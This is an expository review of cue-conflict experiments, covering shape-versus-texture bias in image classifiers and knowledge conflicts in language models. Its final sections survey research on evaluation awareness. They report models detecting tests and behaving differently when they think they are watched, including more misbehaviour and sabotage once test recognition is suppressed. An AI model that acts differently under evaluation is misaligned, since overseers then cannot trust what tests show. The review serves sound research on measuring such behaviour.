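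Han and colleagues show that rivalry is not just a product of impossible geometry, but they did not test whether individual differences in rivalry predict differences in everyday vision. Researchers who use rivalry to compare patients with healthy people would need a test like the one Van Engen, Xie and Chandrasekaran applied to the McGurk effect. For example, they could measure how quickly each person's perception alternates and how well the same person recognises objects partly hidden behind a fence.

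## Image classifiers tested with conflicting shape and texture

Researchers also use conflicting cues to compare people with artificial neural networks. The best-known test examines whether an image classifier follows an object's shape or its texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues introduced it in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) to settle a disagreement about convolutional networks. Many researchers believed that these networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Other findings suggested that the networks rely on texture. For example, they could still classify pictures that had an object's texture but not its overall shape, and they did badly with sketches.

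Geirhos and colleagues first removed cues by turning photographs into black silhouettes or drawings of edges, which networks recognised much less accurately than people did. The networks may have done worse because they needed texture, or because they had been trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories that contains hardly any silhouettes. Networks often do badly with out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike those in their training. The researchers therefore turned to conflict images, which seemed more natural because their statistics are closer to those of photographs.

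### A cat with elephant skin

The researchers collected 160 pictures of single objects on white backgrounds, ten from each of 16 categories such as cat, car and clock. They also collected 48 textures, three per category. The animal textures were typically patches of skin or fur, while those for manufactured objects were often pictures of many copies of the object, such as bottles crowded together. All four networks in the main comparison classified all of these pictures correctly, so an inability to recognise the source pictures could not explain a wrong answer to a combined image.

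They combined the pictures by style transfer. A program passes both pictures through a trained network and records how its filters respond. From the object picture it keeps the responses at each position, which preserve the layout. From the texture picture it keeps only how strongly each pair of filters responds together, averaged over the whole picture:

G_ij = average over all positions of (response of filter i × response of filter j).

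The averaging discards information about where things were. The program then adjusts the pixels of a new image until it has roughly the layout of the first picture and the averages of the second. Ziemba and colleagues used a similar method to make their textures for testing V2.

Pairing 16 shape categories with 16 texture categories gives 256 combinations, and five images of each make 1,280. The researchers excluded 80 of these from the analysis because their shape and texture came from the same category.

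Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern. The noise limits further processing in the brain, which makes the comparison with networks that process an image in a single pass fairer. People then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 category icons. The researchers told them there was no right or wrong answer. They converted the networks' 1,000 ImageNet labels into the same 16 categories.

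If an observer names the shape category n_S times and the texture category n_T times, then

shape bias = n_S / (n_S + n_T).

Shape bias is the percentage of answers that match the shape, counting only answers that match either the shape or the texture. It was 96% for people, 22% for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, and between 17% and 43% for three older networks. For an image of a cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50's top three answers were Indian elephant (64%), the indri, a lemur (26%), and black swan (10%). Its top three answers were the same for an image of elephant skin alone.

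Two more groups of ten people saw the same images. Those told to ignore texture answered almost exactly as the first group had. Those told to ignore shape and name the texture still showed a substantial shape bias. Either people find shape very hard to disregard, or this last group could not recognise many of the textures.

*Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, an earlier paper from 2017, instead reported a strong shape bias in 15 copies of a network called Inception. But according to Geirhos and colleagues, that work compared shape with colour. A network could prefer shape to colour and texture to shape, so a shape bias means little unless the competing cue is specified. The 15 copies also differed in their bias despite similar accuracy, and each copy's bias fluctuated strongly during training.

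### Retraining the network

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the texture bias came from the training photographs rather than the networks' design. To test this, they gave every ImageNet picture the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%.

They also tested BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that only use small windows of an image and can't relate distant parts. In this test, an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the network's top five. With windows of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet reached 70% on ordinary ImageNet pictures, compared with 93% for the full network. On the painted pictures, the BagNet reached 10% and the full network 79%. Small details are therefore enough to classify most ImageNet photographs, so a network trained on those photographs has little need to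 learn whole shapes.

This is an unusually direct explanation of a cue preference. Experimenters can shift a person's cue weights a little with feedback from touch, but they can't raise the same person again in a world without informative textures.

### Children and newer networks

Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, showed 240 of the conflict images to 52 children and adolescents aged 4 to 15, mixed with ordinary photographs to keep the task intuitive. They turned the experiment into a game and set no time limit for answers. They also tested three adults. Shape bias was about 88% in the youngest group and between 88% and 97% across all ages. Six-year-olds don't yet fuse disparity and texture as adults do, but they already prefer shape to texture.

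Huber and colleagues tested networks trained on as many as 3.6 billion images, and all of them had a lower shape bias than people. More training data does not necessarily increase shape bias. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) found a shape bias of 21% both in a standard ResNet-50 and in one trained with 100 million additional images.

Newer training methods haven't consistently raised shape bias either. In 2026, Kim and colleagues tested eight versions of ResNet-50 trained with such methods, which include mixing training images together or masking parts of them. Their shape bias was between 19% and 22%, no higher than the standard version's 22%, although they were more accurate on ImageNet. CMT-B, which combines convolution with transformer attention, had the highest ImageNet accuracy in the comparison and a shape bias of 30%.

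Some networks score much higher. In adversarial training, researchers repeatedly alter the training images slightly so that the network misclassifies them, then train it to classify the altered images correctly. The most strongly trained network of this kind had a shape bias of 74%. Kim and colleagues also tested OpenCLIP, which learns from pictures paired with captions. Two of its three versions had no significant preference for either cue on the conflict images. These are classifiers and image encoders, so the scores don't show how large multimodal models that answer questions about pictures would respond.

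### What people can see in the images

Burgert and colleagues object that the borrowed textures carry other cues, that these textures fill the background, and that the icons show silhouettes. The way Geirhos and colleagues chose textures supports the first objection. A picture of many bottles contains many small bottle outlines, and style transfer can carry pieces of them into the new image, so a network that labels the image "bottle" may be recognising a shape.

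A control experiment in the original paper gives some support to the objection about the background. Geirhos and colleagues cut textures to the outline of an object and left the background white. Networks still favoured texture, but less strongly, so the textured background may have contributed to the original result. But cutting out a silhouette also removes the contours inside the object, which should weaken the shape cue, so the control doesn't isolate the effect of the background.

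Huber and colleagues' participants answered by pointing to icons, so the objection about silhouettes may apply to the children too. In their own experiment, Burgert and colleagues replaced the icons with written names and added a "not clear" button. They did not repeat the conflict test with these names, so their results don't show how much the icons mattered.

Kim and colleagues raised a more basic doubt by asking 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in each conflict image. People named the shape correctly 78% of the time but the texture only 42%. They also agreed with each other more about shape than texture, with Fleiss' kappa values of 0.73 and 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

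This difference can produce a shape bias without any preference for shape. Suppose a viewer recognises the shape in 78% of images and the texture in 42%, independently, and tosses a coin when both are recognisable. The viewer recognises only the shape in 45% of images, only the texture in 9%, and both in 33%. Splitting the 33% equally gives 62% shape answers and 26% texture answers, so the shape bias is 62/(62 + 26), or about 70%. People's shape bias of 96% is well above this, so they probably do prefer shape, but less strongly than a comparison with 50% suggests. The calculation is rough because the two studies displayed the images under different conditions.

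### Accuracy lost without each cue

Burgert and colleagues suppressed one feature at a time and measured how much performance dropped, instead of measuring preference between features. They altered 50 photographs from each of the 16 categories in four ways.

They disrupted global shape by cutting each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the squares. A 6 by 6 grid also disrupted local shape, such as the outline of a paw. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths small variations in brightness but mostly preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale. Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any picture.

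The table shows the accuracy on altered pictures as a percentage of the accuracy on the originals.

| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
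| CLIP, trained on pictures with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 retained 80% of its accuracy when texture was weakened but only 28% when local shape was disrupted. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not inherently biased towards texture, and that older ones depend heavily on local shape. Disrupting local shape also reduced people's accuracy more than the other alterations did, though much less than it reduced the standard ResNet-50's. CLIP's pattern of losses was the closest to people's.

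The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture, but one retained 28% of its accuracy with disrupted local shape and the other retained 62%. Modern training recipes from the same family hardly changed the network's score on the conflict images, so the two tests can give very different results.

Researchers can also use suppression where conflict images would make little sense. Burgert and colleagues applied it to networks trained on medical and aerial pictures. Colour mattered most for many of the medical collections, which include pictures of skin and blood cells. Texture mattered more for aerial photographs than for ordinary ones, probably because fields and housing estates look like repeating patterns from above. A preference for shape would not necessarily help a network classify such pictures.

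### Shuffled squares are unnatural too

The altered photographs are also unlike the images the networks were trained on. Shuffling puts unrelated squares side by side and creates straight seams not found in ordinary photographs. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such artefacts may affect a network independently of the feature the alteration was meant to suppress.

The seams could affect even a network that uses no large shapes. In a picture 224 pixels wide, each square of the 6 by 6 grid is about 37 pixels wide. Only about 2% of possible 33 by 33 pixel windows lie entirely inside one square and so avoid the seams, compared with about 62% of 9 by 9 pixel windows. If a network recognised only patches of fur 33 pixels wide, almost every patch would therefore contain a seam. The network's accuracy might fall sharply, and an experimenter could mistake this for reliance on the shapes of parts.

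Training on images like those in the tests may also explain some of the differences between networks. Modern training often masks part of a picture or pastes in part of another, and Burgert and colleagues point out that these alterations resemble the ones they used in their tests. The modern ResNet-50 may therefore have learned to tolerate broken pictures without relying any less on local shape in intact ones. One way to check would be to draw the grid lines without moving the squares, and subtract the resulting drop in accuracy from the drop caused by shuffling.

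The alterations also differ in strength, the problem Jiang and colleagues raised about suppression in general. Burgert and colleagues measured how much of each feature remained, using two image statistics for texture and two for shape. With almost the same filter settings as in the main experiment, the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture score, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left 18% of the shape score. A network could therefore rely equally on shape and texture and still lose much more accuracy from the shuffle. Dividing the loss in accuracy by the loss in the feature score would not correct for this, because the statistics are only rough measures of what a network uses.

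These results are good evidence that convolutional networks don't need fine texture to recognise ordinary objects, but weaker evidence that local shape matters more than texture. The choice of photographs may also have affected the results, because a ResNet-50 had classified most of them with great confidence. Such pictures probably contain several strong cues, any one of which may be enough for recognition when another is weakened.

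### One cue at a time

Kim and colleagues designed a test called REFINED-BIAS to address the problems of both methods. Each image contains one cue, either shape or texture. For shape, a program finds the object in a photograph, blurs its interior and draws the remaining contours in white on black. For texture, it cuts patches from inside the object and rearranges them to remove larger structures. The set has 6,000 images from 20 categories.

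People recognised the cues in the new images more easily than those in the conflict images. Average accuracy was 99% for shape and 87% for texture, and agreement between viewers was 0.98 and 0.80 on Fleiss' kappa. The comparison somewhat favours the new images because their 66 viewers had to name one thing in each picture, while the 22 viewers of the conflict images had to name two.

Kim and colleagues also changed the scoring. The original test limits a network's answer to the 16 categories. If the network ranks rabbit first and cat second for a picture, and rabbit isn't among the 16, its answer becomes "cat" and may count as recognition of a cat's shape. For convolutional networks, this limit raised the share of shapes named from the 4% mentioned earlier to 20%, and the share of textures from 21% to 30%.

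For most individual networks, restricting the labels changed shape bias much less than the large increase in those averages suggests. ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 19% with all labels and 22% with the restricted set. Restricting the labels is also reasonable for comparing networks with people, who had to choose from 16 icons and couldn't answer "rabbit" either. The full set is better for finding out what a network would ordinarily answer.

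Their objection to the shape-bias formula is stronger. Its division discards how often a network recognised anything, so in their example a network that names 8% of shapes and 2% of textures scores 80%, the same as one that names 80% of shapes and 20% of textures.

REFINED-BIAS therefore reports the two cues separately. A network gets 1 point for an image if the correct label is its first choice, 1/2 if it is the second, 1/3 if it is the third, and so on down the full list. Its average score over the shape images is its shape sensitivity, and its average over the texture images is its texture sensitivity. The table gives both sensitivities for five versions of ResNet-50, along with each version's shape bias on the original conflict images.

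| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias in conflicts | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Modern recipe (A1) | 21% | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary and painted pictures | 37% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Ordinary and painted pictures, then ordinary ones only | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Strongest adversarial training | 74% | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The modern recipe barely changed shape bias but made the network much better at recognising both cues. Adversarial training greatly raised shape bias but made the network worse at recognising either cue alone. Kim and colleagues regard the high shape bias of adversarially trained networks as a fault of the conflict test, because the training isn't designed to teach shape. That doesn't follow, because training can have effects it wasn't designed to have. Gavrikov and Keuper describe such networks as making little use of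 fine detail, so they could easily ignore the texture in a conflict image and also be poor at recognising white outlines on black.

Single-cue images test which cues a network can use, and conflict images test which one it follows when both are present. The toy classifier, for example, answers correctly from either cue alone but follows the same one in every conflict.

### Categories that are easy to recognise from one cue

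REFINED-BIAS makes its cues clear partly by using different objects for shape and texture. Its shape images come only from ten categories with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses and clocks, while its texture images come from ten others with distinctive surfaces, such as strawberries, cheetahs and brain coral. A difference between a network's sensitivity to shape and its sensitivity to texture may therefore come partly from the choice of objects.

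Kim and colleagues checked whether the test detected the expected effects of several kinds of training. Four kinds were expected to increase the preference for shape, and all four did so significantly. When the researchers used less distinctive categories, none of the four effects was significant. They conclude that distinctive categories are necessary for a reliable measurement.

That is a good reason to use such categories in a diagnostic test, but it limits what we can infer from the scores about ordinary recognition. A dog's outline, fur, colour and surroundings all help identify it, but none is decisive, and many objects are more like dogs than hourglasses in this respect. Brunswik would have wanted the test objects sampled from those a network has to classify. The expected effects are also assumptions. If a kind of training expected to make networks rely more on shape did not do so,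 a test that showed no effect would be correct.

The images are also unusual for networks. Convolutional networks named 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures, far more than in the conflict images but well below people's accuracy. Some of the errors may come from the white lines and rearranged patches. Geirhos and colleagues turned to conflict images because silhouettes posed the same problem.

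### Shape bias and accuracy on ordinary pictures

Geirhos and colleagues argued that networks are more accurate and less vulnerable to distorted images when they rely more on shape. A network trained on both ordinary and painted pictures, then only on ordinary ones, correctly classified 76.7% of ImageNet photographs, slightly more than the standard network's 76.1%. It was also better at locating objects in a separate set of photographs.

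The later measurements make it doubtful that shape bias caused this improvement. Kim and colleagues found that the same network had a shape bias of only 23%, almost the same as the standard network's. Training only on painted pictures produced a shape bias of 81% but reduced ImageNet accuracy to 60%.

The results for distorted images are similar. The network trained only on painted pictures performed better than the standard one on most of the distortions that Geirhos and colleagues tested, including noise and low contrast, but not on blur. On a broader set of 15 distortions, its average error score was slightly higher than the standard network's, at 77.3 compared with 76.7. The network trained on both kinds of picture had the lowest error score, 69.3, although its shape bias was much lower than that of the network trained only on painted pictures. Variety in the training pictures may have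 helped more than a preference for shape. Gavrikov and Keuper cite another study in which a training method raised shape bias without making networks more robust to distortion.

Gavrikov and Keuper tested the relation between shape bias and accuracy more widely with 48 networks, all ResNet-50s, so differences in architecture could not explain the results. Higher shape bias correlated strongly with lower accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Among the networks without adversarial training, shape bias did not correlate significantly with accuracy on distorted images, but it had a moderate positive correlation with accuracy on sketches, paintings and similar pictures. The latter result makes sense because a sketch, much like a conflict image, has an object's shape without its usual texture. A conflict test may predict a network's behaviour best when an ordinary cue is missing or misleading.

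Among adversarially trained networks, those with a shape bias of about 50% did best on sketches and similar pictures, and those with a higher or lower bias did worse. A single correlation across all 48 networks would not show this pattern.

Kim and colleagues found that whether shape bias rises or falls with accuracy depends on which networks one compares. Among ResNet-50s with different training, the more accurate ones tended to have a lower shape bias, as Gavrikov and Keuper had found. Shape bias tended to rise with accuracy among networks with different architectures but similar training. For example, the BagNet with the smallest windows had a shape bias of 7% and an ImageNet accuracy of 46%, while the much deeper ResNet-152 had 29% and 78%. Better architectures can relate more distant parts of an image, which helps them both recognize shapes and classify images accurately. Better training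 of one architecture can raise accuracy without changing which cue the network follows when shape and texture conflict.

Kim and colleagues measured shape and texture sensitivity separately in the ResNet-50s, and both were higher in the more accurate networks. They take this as evidence that using both cues improves performance. More accurate networks may also do better with most kinds of picture, including outlines and patches. To show that sensitivity to a cue causes higher accuracy, researchers would have to change the sensitivity while keeping the rest of the training the same.

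### How networks differ from human observers

A person who sees a cat with elephant skin can recognise that someone has combined two pictures, so the shape and texture have different sources. There is no evident reason for a feedforward classifier, which processes an image in a single pass from input to answer, to make this kind of causal inference. Each ImageNet photograph has one correct label, and its shape and texture nearly always belong to the same object, so training never rewards the network for detecting a conflict between them.

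This removes one reason to expect a network to process conflicts differently, but it doesn't guarantee that the weights are the same. A network's units are nonlinear, so a combination of features that never occurred in training may have effects that neither feature has alone. Networks can also learn to judge whether signals share a source. Rideaux and colleagues trained one on a task that required this judgment for visual and vestibular motion.

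Classifiers also differ from people in having to give a single answer. People in Kim and colleagues' study could often name both the shape and the texture. A classifier may also represent both but still report only one. Burgert and colleagues cite research showing that the deeper layers of convolutional networks contain information about shape, although the networks don't consistently use it to classify. A network that classifies mainly by texture can therefore still contain a lot of information about shape. Researchers can check this by recording the network's internal activity, and they can remove particular filters to see which answers change, as Goncalves and Welchman did with their model of depth perception.

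Experimenters with access to a network can also improve the conflict test. The original images combine complete textures with complete shapes, so they show which cue determines the network's answer but not how much it outweighs the other. Geirhos and colleagues made their painted ImageNet pictures with a faster style-transfer method that has an adjustable strength, which they set to the maximum. An experimenter could raise the strength in small steps to find where a network's answer changes from cat to elephant. This resembles the small conflicts used in depth research, although equal steps in the setting may not produce equal changes in the network's input. Since a network doesn't tire or learn during the test, it could classify thousands of such images.

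Networks and people could get identical scores and still recognise objects in different ways. Huber and colleagues compared which noisy photographs different observers got wrong, using a version of kappa that corrects for the agreement expected from their accuracy. Kappa averaged 0.36 between people of different ages and 0.13 between people and networks. If two observers were each right 80% of the time, they would both be right or both be wrong on 68% of images by chance. A kappa of 0.36 would raise this to about 80%, and one of 0.13 to about 72%. Networks and people tended to find different pictures difficult, even though these pictures contained no conflict between shape and texture.

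## Language models given conflicting or contrived inputs

People often read documents that contradict something they learned earlier, because facts change and writers make mistakes. Large language models, which generate text in reply to a written prompt, face the same problem when a user or a search engine supplies a document that disagrees with their training data. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict. To study it, they put a passage with a contrary claim into the prompt, ask a question about it, and use the answer to infer whether the model relies on the passage or on its training. Unlike images of cats with elephant skin, these conflicts arise in normal use, so the objection to unnatural stimuli applies mainly to the way experimenters write the passages.

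### Swapping one name for another

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, made conflicts by changing a single name. They took questions that a model had answered correctly from a passage and used a program to replace the answer wherever it appeared in that passage. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan instead of Germany on April 6, 1917. Asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

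A model trained on a general set of questions rarely gave the substituted name more than half the time, and it gave the original name up to 20% of the time. For a model trained on questions about the news, the second figure reached 75%. Longpre and colleagues summarised the results with

memorisation ratio = p_o / (p_o + p_s),

where p_o is the share of answers that give the original name and p_s the share that give the substitute. The ratio was higher for larger models. Like shape bias, it leaves out all other answers, which were common in this experiment and usually wrong.

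Swapping names can also leave a passage incoherent. When the new name was of the same type as the old one, people judged it grammatical in 84% of passages, compared with 98% for unaltered passages. Grammatical swaps can still be absurd. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) describes one that made "Heartbreak Hotel" the answer to a question about which team the Lions played on Thanksgiving. The rest of the passage may also still support the original answer. A declaration of war in April 1917 fits Germany but not Taiwan, so a model that answers "Germany" may be using the date, a residual cue, as well as its memory.

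### Passages written to support the false answer

In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared passages in which a name had been swapped with coherent passages written to support a different answer. They asked each of eight models a question, such as who the chief scientist of Google DeepMind is, and had it give its answer with some background. They then replaced the answer (Demis Hassabis) with another of the same type (Jeff Dean) and had ChatGPT write a new passage supporting the replacement. They dropped any question on which a model changed its answer after reading its own background text.

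When the passages contained swapped names, the models tended to keep their original answers, despite instructions to use the passage. For example, when a passage described London as the capital of the USA and the home of the Washington Monument, ChatGPT still answered Washington. When the passages were newly written, the models usually adopted the false answer. GPT-4's memorisation ratio was 9% when it was given two such passages and none supporting its original answer.

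The ratio rose to 65% when GPT-4 was given one passage for each answer, which Xie and colleagues describe as confirmation bias. For some models, however, the order of the passages mattered more than their content. Llama2-7B had a ratio of 33% when the passage that agreed with its memory came first and 83% when it came second, so it is hard to say that the model favored either source.

The experiment shows that changing how a conflict is made can reverse the result, but it doesn't show that coherence alone caused the reversal, because the new passages also offered more support for their claims. One passage named Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France and cited an official government website. That passage is coherent but very implausible, so coherence and plausibility need separate tests.

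### Plausible and implausible contradictions

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) deliberately varied the plausibility of contradictions to a model's answers. One example concerns the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. If a model attributes them to a boulder from an asteroid, a plausible contradiction is that the gravity of Mars caused them, and an implausible one is that a dance party did.

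The researchers told GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, to answer from memory and ignore the passage. Its accuracy was 89% when the passage agreed with its memory, 34% when the passage contradicted it plausibly and 72% when the contradiction was implausible. When told to answer only from the passage, the model was about 31 percentage points less accurate on implausible passages than on those that agreed with its memory. Under both instructions, it sometimes used the source it was supposed to ignore. Conflict made little difference when models only had to copy a sentence. A knowledge-conflict test thus measures how a model responds to a particular instruction as well as which source it relies on.

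The plausible passages came from existing collections of realistic documents, while the implausible ones were passages rewritten by a language model. Some of the difference in results could therefore come from the rewriting.

A reader can reject an implausible claim without trusting the passage any less than usual. Imagine a reader who knows that passages give the right answer 95% of the time and each of five wrong answers 1% of the time. From memory, the reader gives answer A a 90% chance, B a 9% chance and C one chance in 10,000. If an answer has probability p before reading, its probability after reading a passage that supports it is

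0.95p / (0.95p + 0.01(1 − p)).

This is about 90% for B and about 1% for C, so the reader switches to B but keeps A when given C. An experimenter would conclude that this reader ignores documents after testing only claims like C, or that it believes them after testing only claims like B. The reader follows the same rule in both cases, as people do in the causal inference models of large cue conflicts.

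*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models with more realistic requests. The researchers chose 86 exam questions in health, psychology and economics that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time. For each question, a language model wrote documents supporting a wrong answer, in styles ranging from a social media post to a scientific article. The researchers included these documents in requests a user might make, such as drafting an official leaflet, and recorded whether each tested model pointed out the false or disputed claim.

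Models nearly always flagged the least plausible documents but flagged only about 25% of the most plausible ones. The plausibility ratings came from the tested models themselves, so the ratings and the warnings may partly reflect the same judgement. Even so, the result agrees with Sun and colleagues' finding that plausible contradictions are harder to resist. In a multiple-choice version, models also accepted the fewest false claims from FaithEval, an older set of passages that contradict common sense. Tests with absurd claims probably make models look better at resisting false documents than they are with the errors users are likely to miss.

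Sun and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kortukov and colleagues in which models given real documents corrected their mistaken answers more reliably than earlier tests had suggested. But the models were more likely to keep a mistaken answer if it appeared anywhere in the document.

Researchers often use another language model to score the answers, which can create its own problems. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) describes a test in which models turned true, false and fictional data into sentences. Its main judge rated the sentences from false data only 0.05 points lower, on a five-point scale, than those from true data. With a different judge, the effect was three to four times as large. Sun and colleagues used GPT-4o to check an answer against a passage that advised putting motor oil on a sore tooth. GPT-4o rejected the answer, even though the answer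 repeated the advice accurately. Like the model being tested, the judge had knowledge that conflicted with the passage.

### How researchers detect evaluation awareness

A contrived passage can also reveal that a model is being tested. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from ordinary use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in 12 models using 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions. After each transcript, they asked the model up to five questions about whether it came from a test. The transcript's score was the share of "test" answers.

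If we pick one test transcript and one real transcript at random, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scores the test higher about 89% of the time, counting ties as half. The weakest models do so 76% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Within each commercial family, the newest model did best.

These scores partly depend on residual cues. Every judge rated transcripts of real use as more genuine when Claude models had written the replies, and the writer's identity explained about 11% of the variance in the scores. Li and colleagues correct for this.

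Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs that six open models recognise tests unprompted, rather than when asked. A pattern in the models' internal activity distinguished test questions from real users' messages better than chance. But at least 94% of each model's replies contained no sign that the model had recognised a test, and the internal pattern hardly predicted which replies did. When the researchers artificially strengthened the pattern in four of the models, a method called steering, those models mentioned tests more often.

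The internal signal may also reflect a prompt's format rather than recognition. Test questions tend to share a standard format, and *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) warns that such measurements can pick up that format, though its evidence comes from one small model. Heidari and colleagues compared users' messages with questions from published tests, so format could have contributed to their result too.

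### Whether behaviour changes

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between a model recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on that recognition. It cites steering experiments from *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) as evidence that recognition can affect actions. When the researchers changed the internal signal for test recognition, the models' compliance with harmful requests also changed.

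The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a similar test that Anthropic ran on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic suppressed internal features associated with, for example, fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned being in a test less often and misbehaved more. This suggests that recognising tests had improved its behaviour, although a feature for suspicious content could also help a model avoid misbehaviour in ordinary use.

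Whether a model behaves better or worse in an artificial situation depends on what it infers about that situation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), an inquiry into a security incident at the UK AI Security Institute, distinguishes two cases. A model that believes it is in a simulation may misbehave because it thinks nothing real is at stake, so the test overestimates misconduct. A model that recognises a test of its conduct may behave better than usual, which leads to an underestimate. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that the model Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its abilities than when it described a test of its limits.

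Contrived inputs can also cause the behaviour that researchers are trying to measure. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites tests of Google's Gemini models in which measured sabotage fell to near zero after researchers made the setting more realistic and gave the models fewer nudges to misbehave. Because the researchers changed both, the result doesn't show how much of the fall was due to greater realism.

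### Human participants who guess the purpose

Psychologists also worry that human participants may work out an experiment's hypothesis from hints in the procedure, called demand characteristics, and act accordingly. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) summarises a framework in which awareness of the hypothesis changes behaviour only if participants also want to comply and have a strategy for doing so. It also cites a study of over 12,000 people in which telling participants the hypothesis did not alter the results.

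In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) gave language models versions of classic psychology experiments, with and without naming the experiment. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, several people working for the experimenter give the same wrong answer about the length of a line, and about a third of real participants go along with them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B never conformed when the prompt didn't name the experiment. When the prompt named it, the model conformed 83% of the time with lines and 39% with invented symbols. In the replies where it conformed, the model gave the correct answer and then overrode it. Naming the experiment had almost no effect on two Llama models.

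This looks like a participant producing the expected result, but Bose points out that the experiment's name may simply work as an instruction to conform. A useful control would be to give the model the name of a different experiment. If the model then behaved as that experiment predicts, regardless of the actual task, the name would be causing the behavior.

The comparison with people fails in several ways. People in a laboratory normally know they are in an experiment and have to guess only its purpose, whereas a model may have no direct information about either. A model's training data may, however, describe the experiment and its usual results. Knowledge also has a limited effect on what people perceive, and the McGurk illusion persists even when participants know that the voice and face do not match. A language model receives the passage, the question and any hint of a test as one text,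 and has no separate perceptual stage that the hint would not affect. Experimenters can also rerun a model with one word changed and no memory of the previous trial, which they can't do with a person.

### Separating incoherence, distrust and suspicion of a test

Three things could explain why the model answered "Washington" to the passage about London. The passage is incoherent, and its mention of the Washington Monument still supports that answer. The model may have inferred that the passage comes from an unreliable source. Or it may have inferred that the question is a test whose expected answer is the true one. The table shows what each explanation alone predicts when an experimenter changes the prompt.

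| Change to the prompt | Incoherent text | Unreliable source | Suspected test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the other sentences to fit the false claim | More answers follow the passage | Little change | Little change |
| Attribute the same passage to a better source | Little change | More answers follow the passage | Little change |
| Put the same passage in a request from ordinary use | Little change | Little change | Answers change |

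Rewriting a passage so that it contradicts itself less can also make it look more professional and less like a trick. Experimenters would therefore need to vary these features separately and in combination, and check how each version affects a model's ratings of the source and of how likely the passage is to be a test.

*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) isolates the effect of a named source on a model's answer by using conflicting descriptions of fictional people, places and products. The descriptions in each pair differ in one detail, such as a date of birth, and are equally plausible and coherent. Models also have no memory of these details, so if changing the named source changes the answer, the source must be responsible.

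Suspicion of a test is harder to rule out. One method is to discard replies whose reasoning mentions a test. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) did this when comparing cues delivered in a user's message with cues delivered through a software tool. For 11 of 15 models, fewer than 5% of replies mentioned a test in any condition. The difference between the two routes remained after such replies were discarded. But Heidari and colleagues' results suggest that a model can detect a test without mentioning it, so this check could miss many cases.

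A more realistic setting may not stop a model from suspecting that it is being tested. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that awareness depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the scenario was. Adding company names and file paths to a prompt may therefore help little if no user would make the request.

Steering could show more directly whether a model fails to follow the passage about London because it suspects a test. Experimenters would weaken the model's internal signal for tests. If the model then followed the passage, and its answers about ordinary documents did not change, suspicion of a test would be a likely cause. Experimenters would have to steer gently, because Heidari and colleagues found that strong steering could make a model return empty replies. The experiment would also need a signal that tracks tests rather than the format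 of the prompt.
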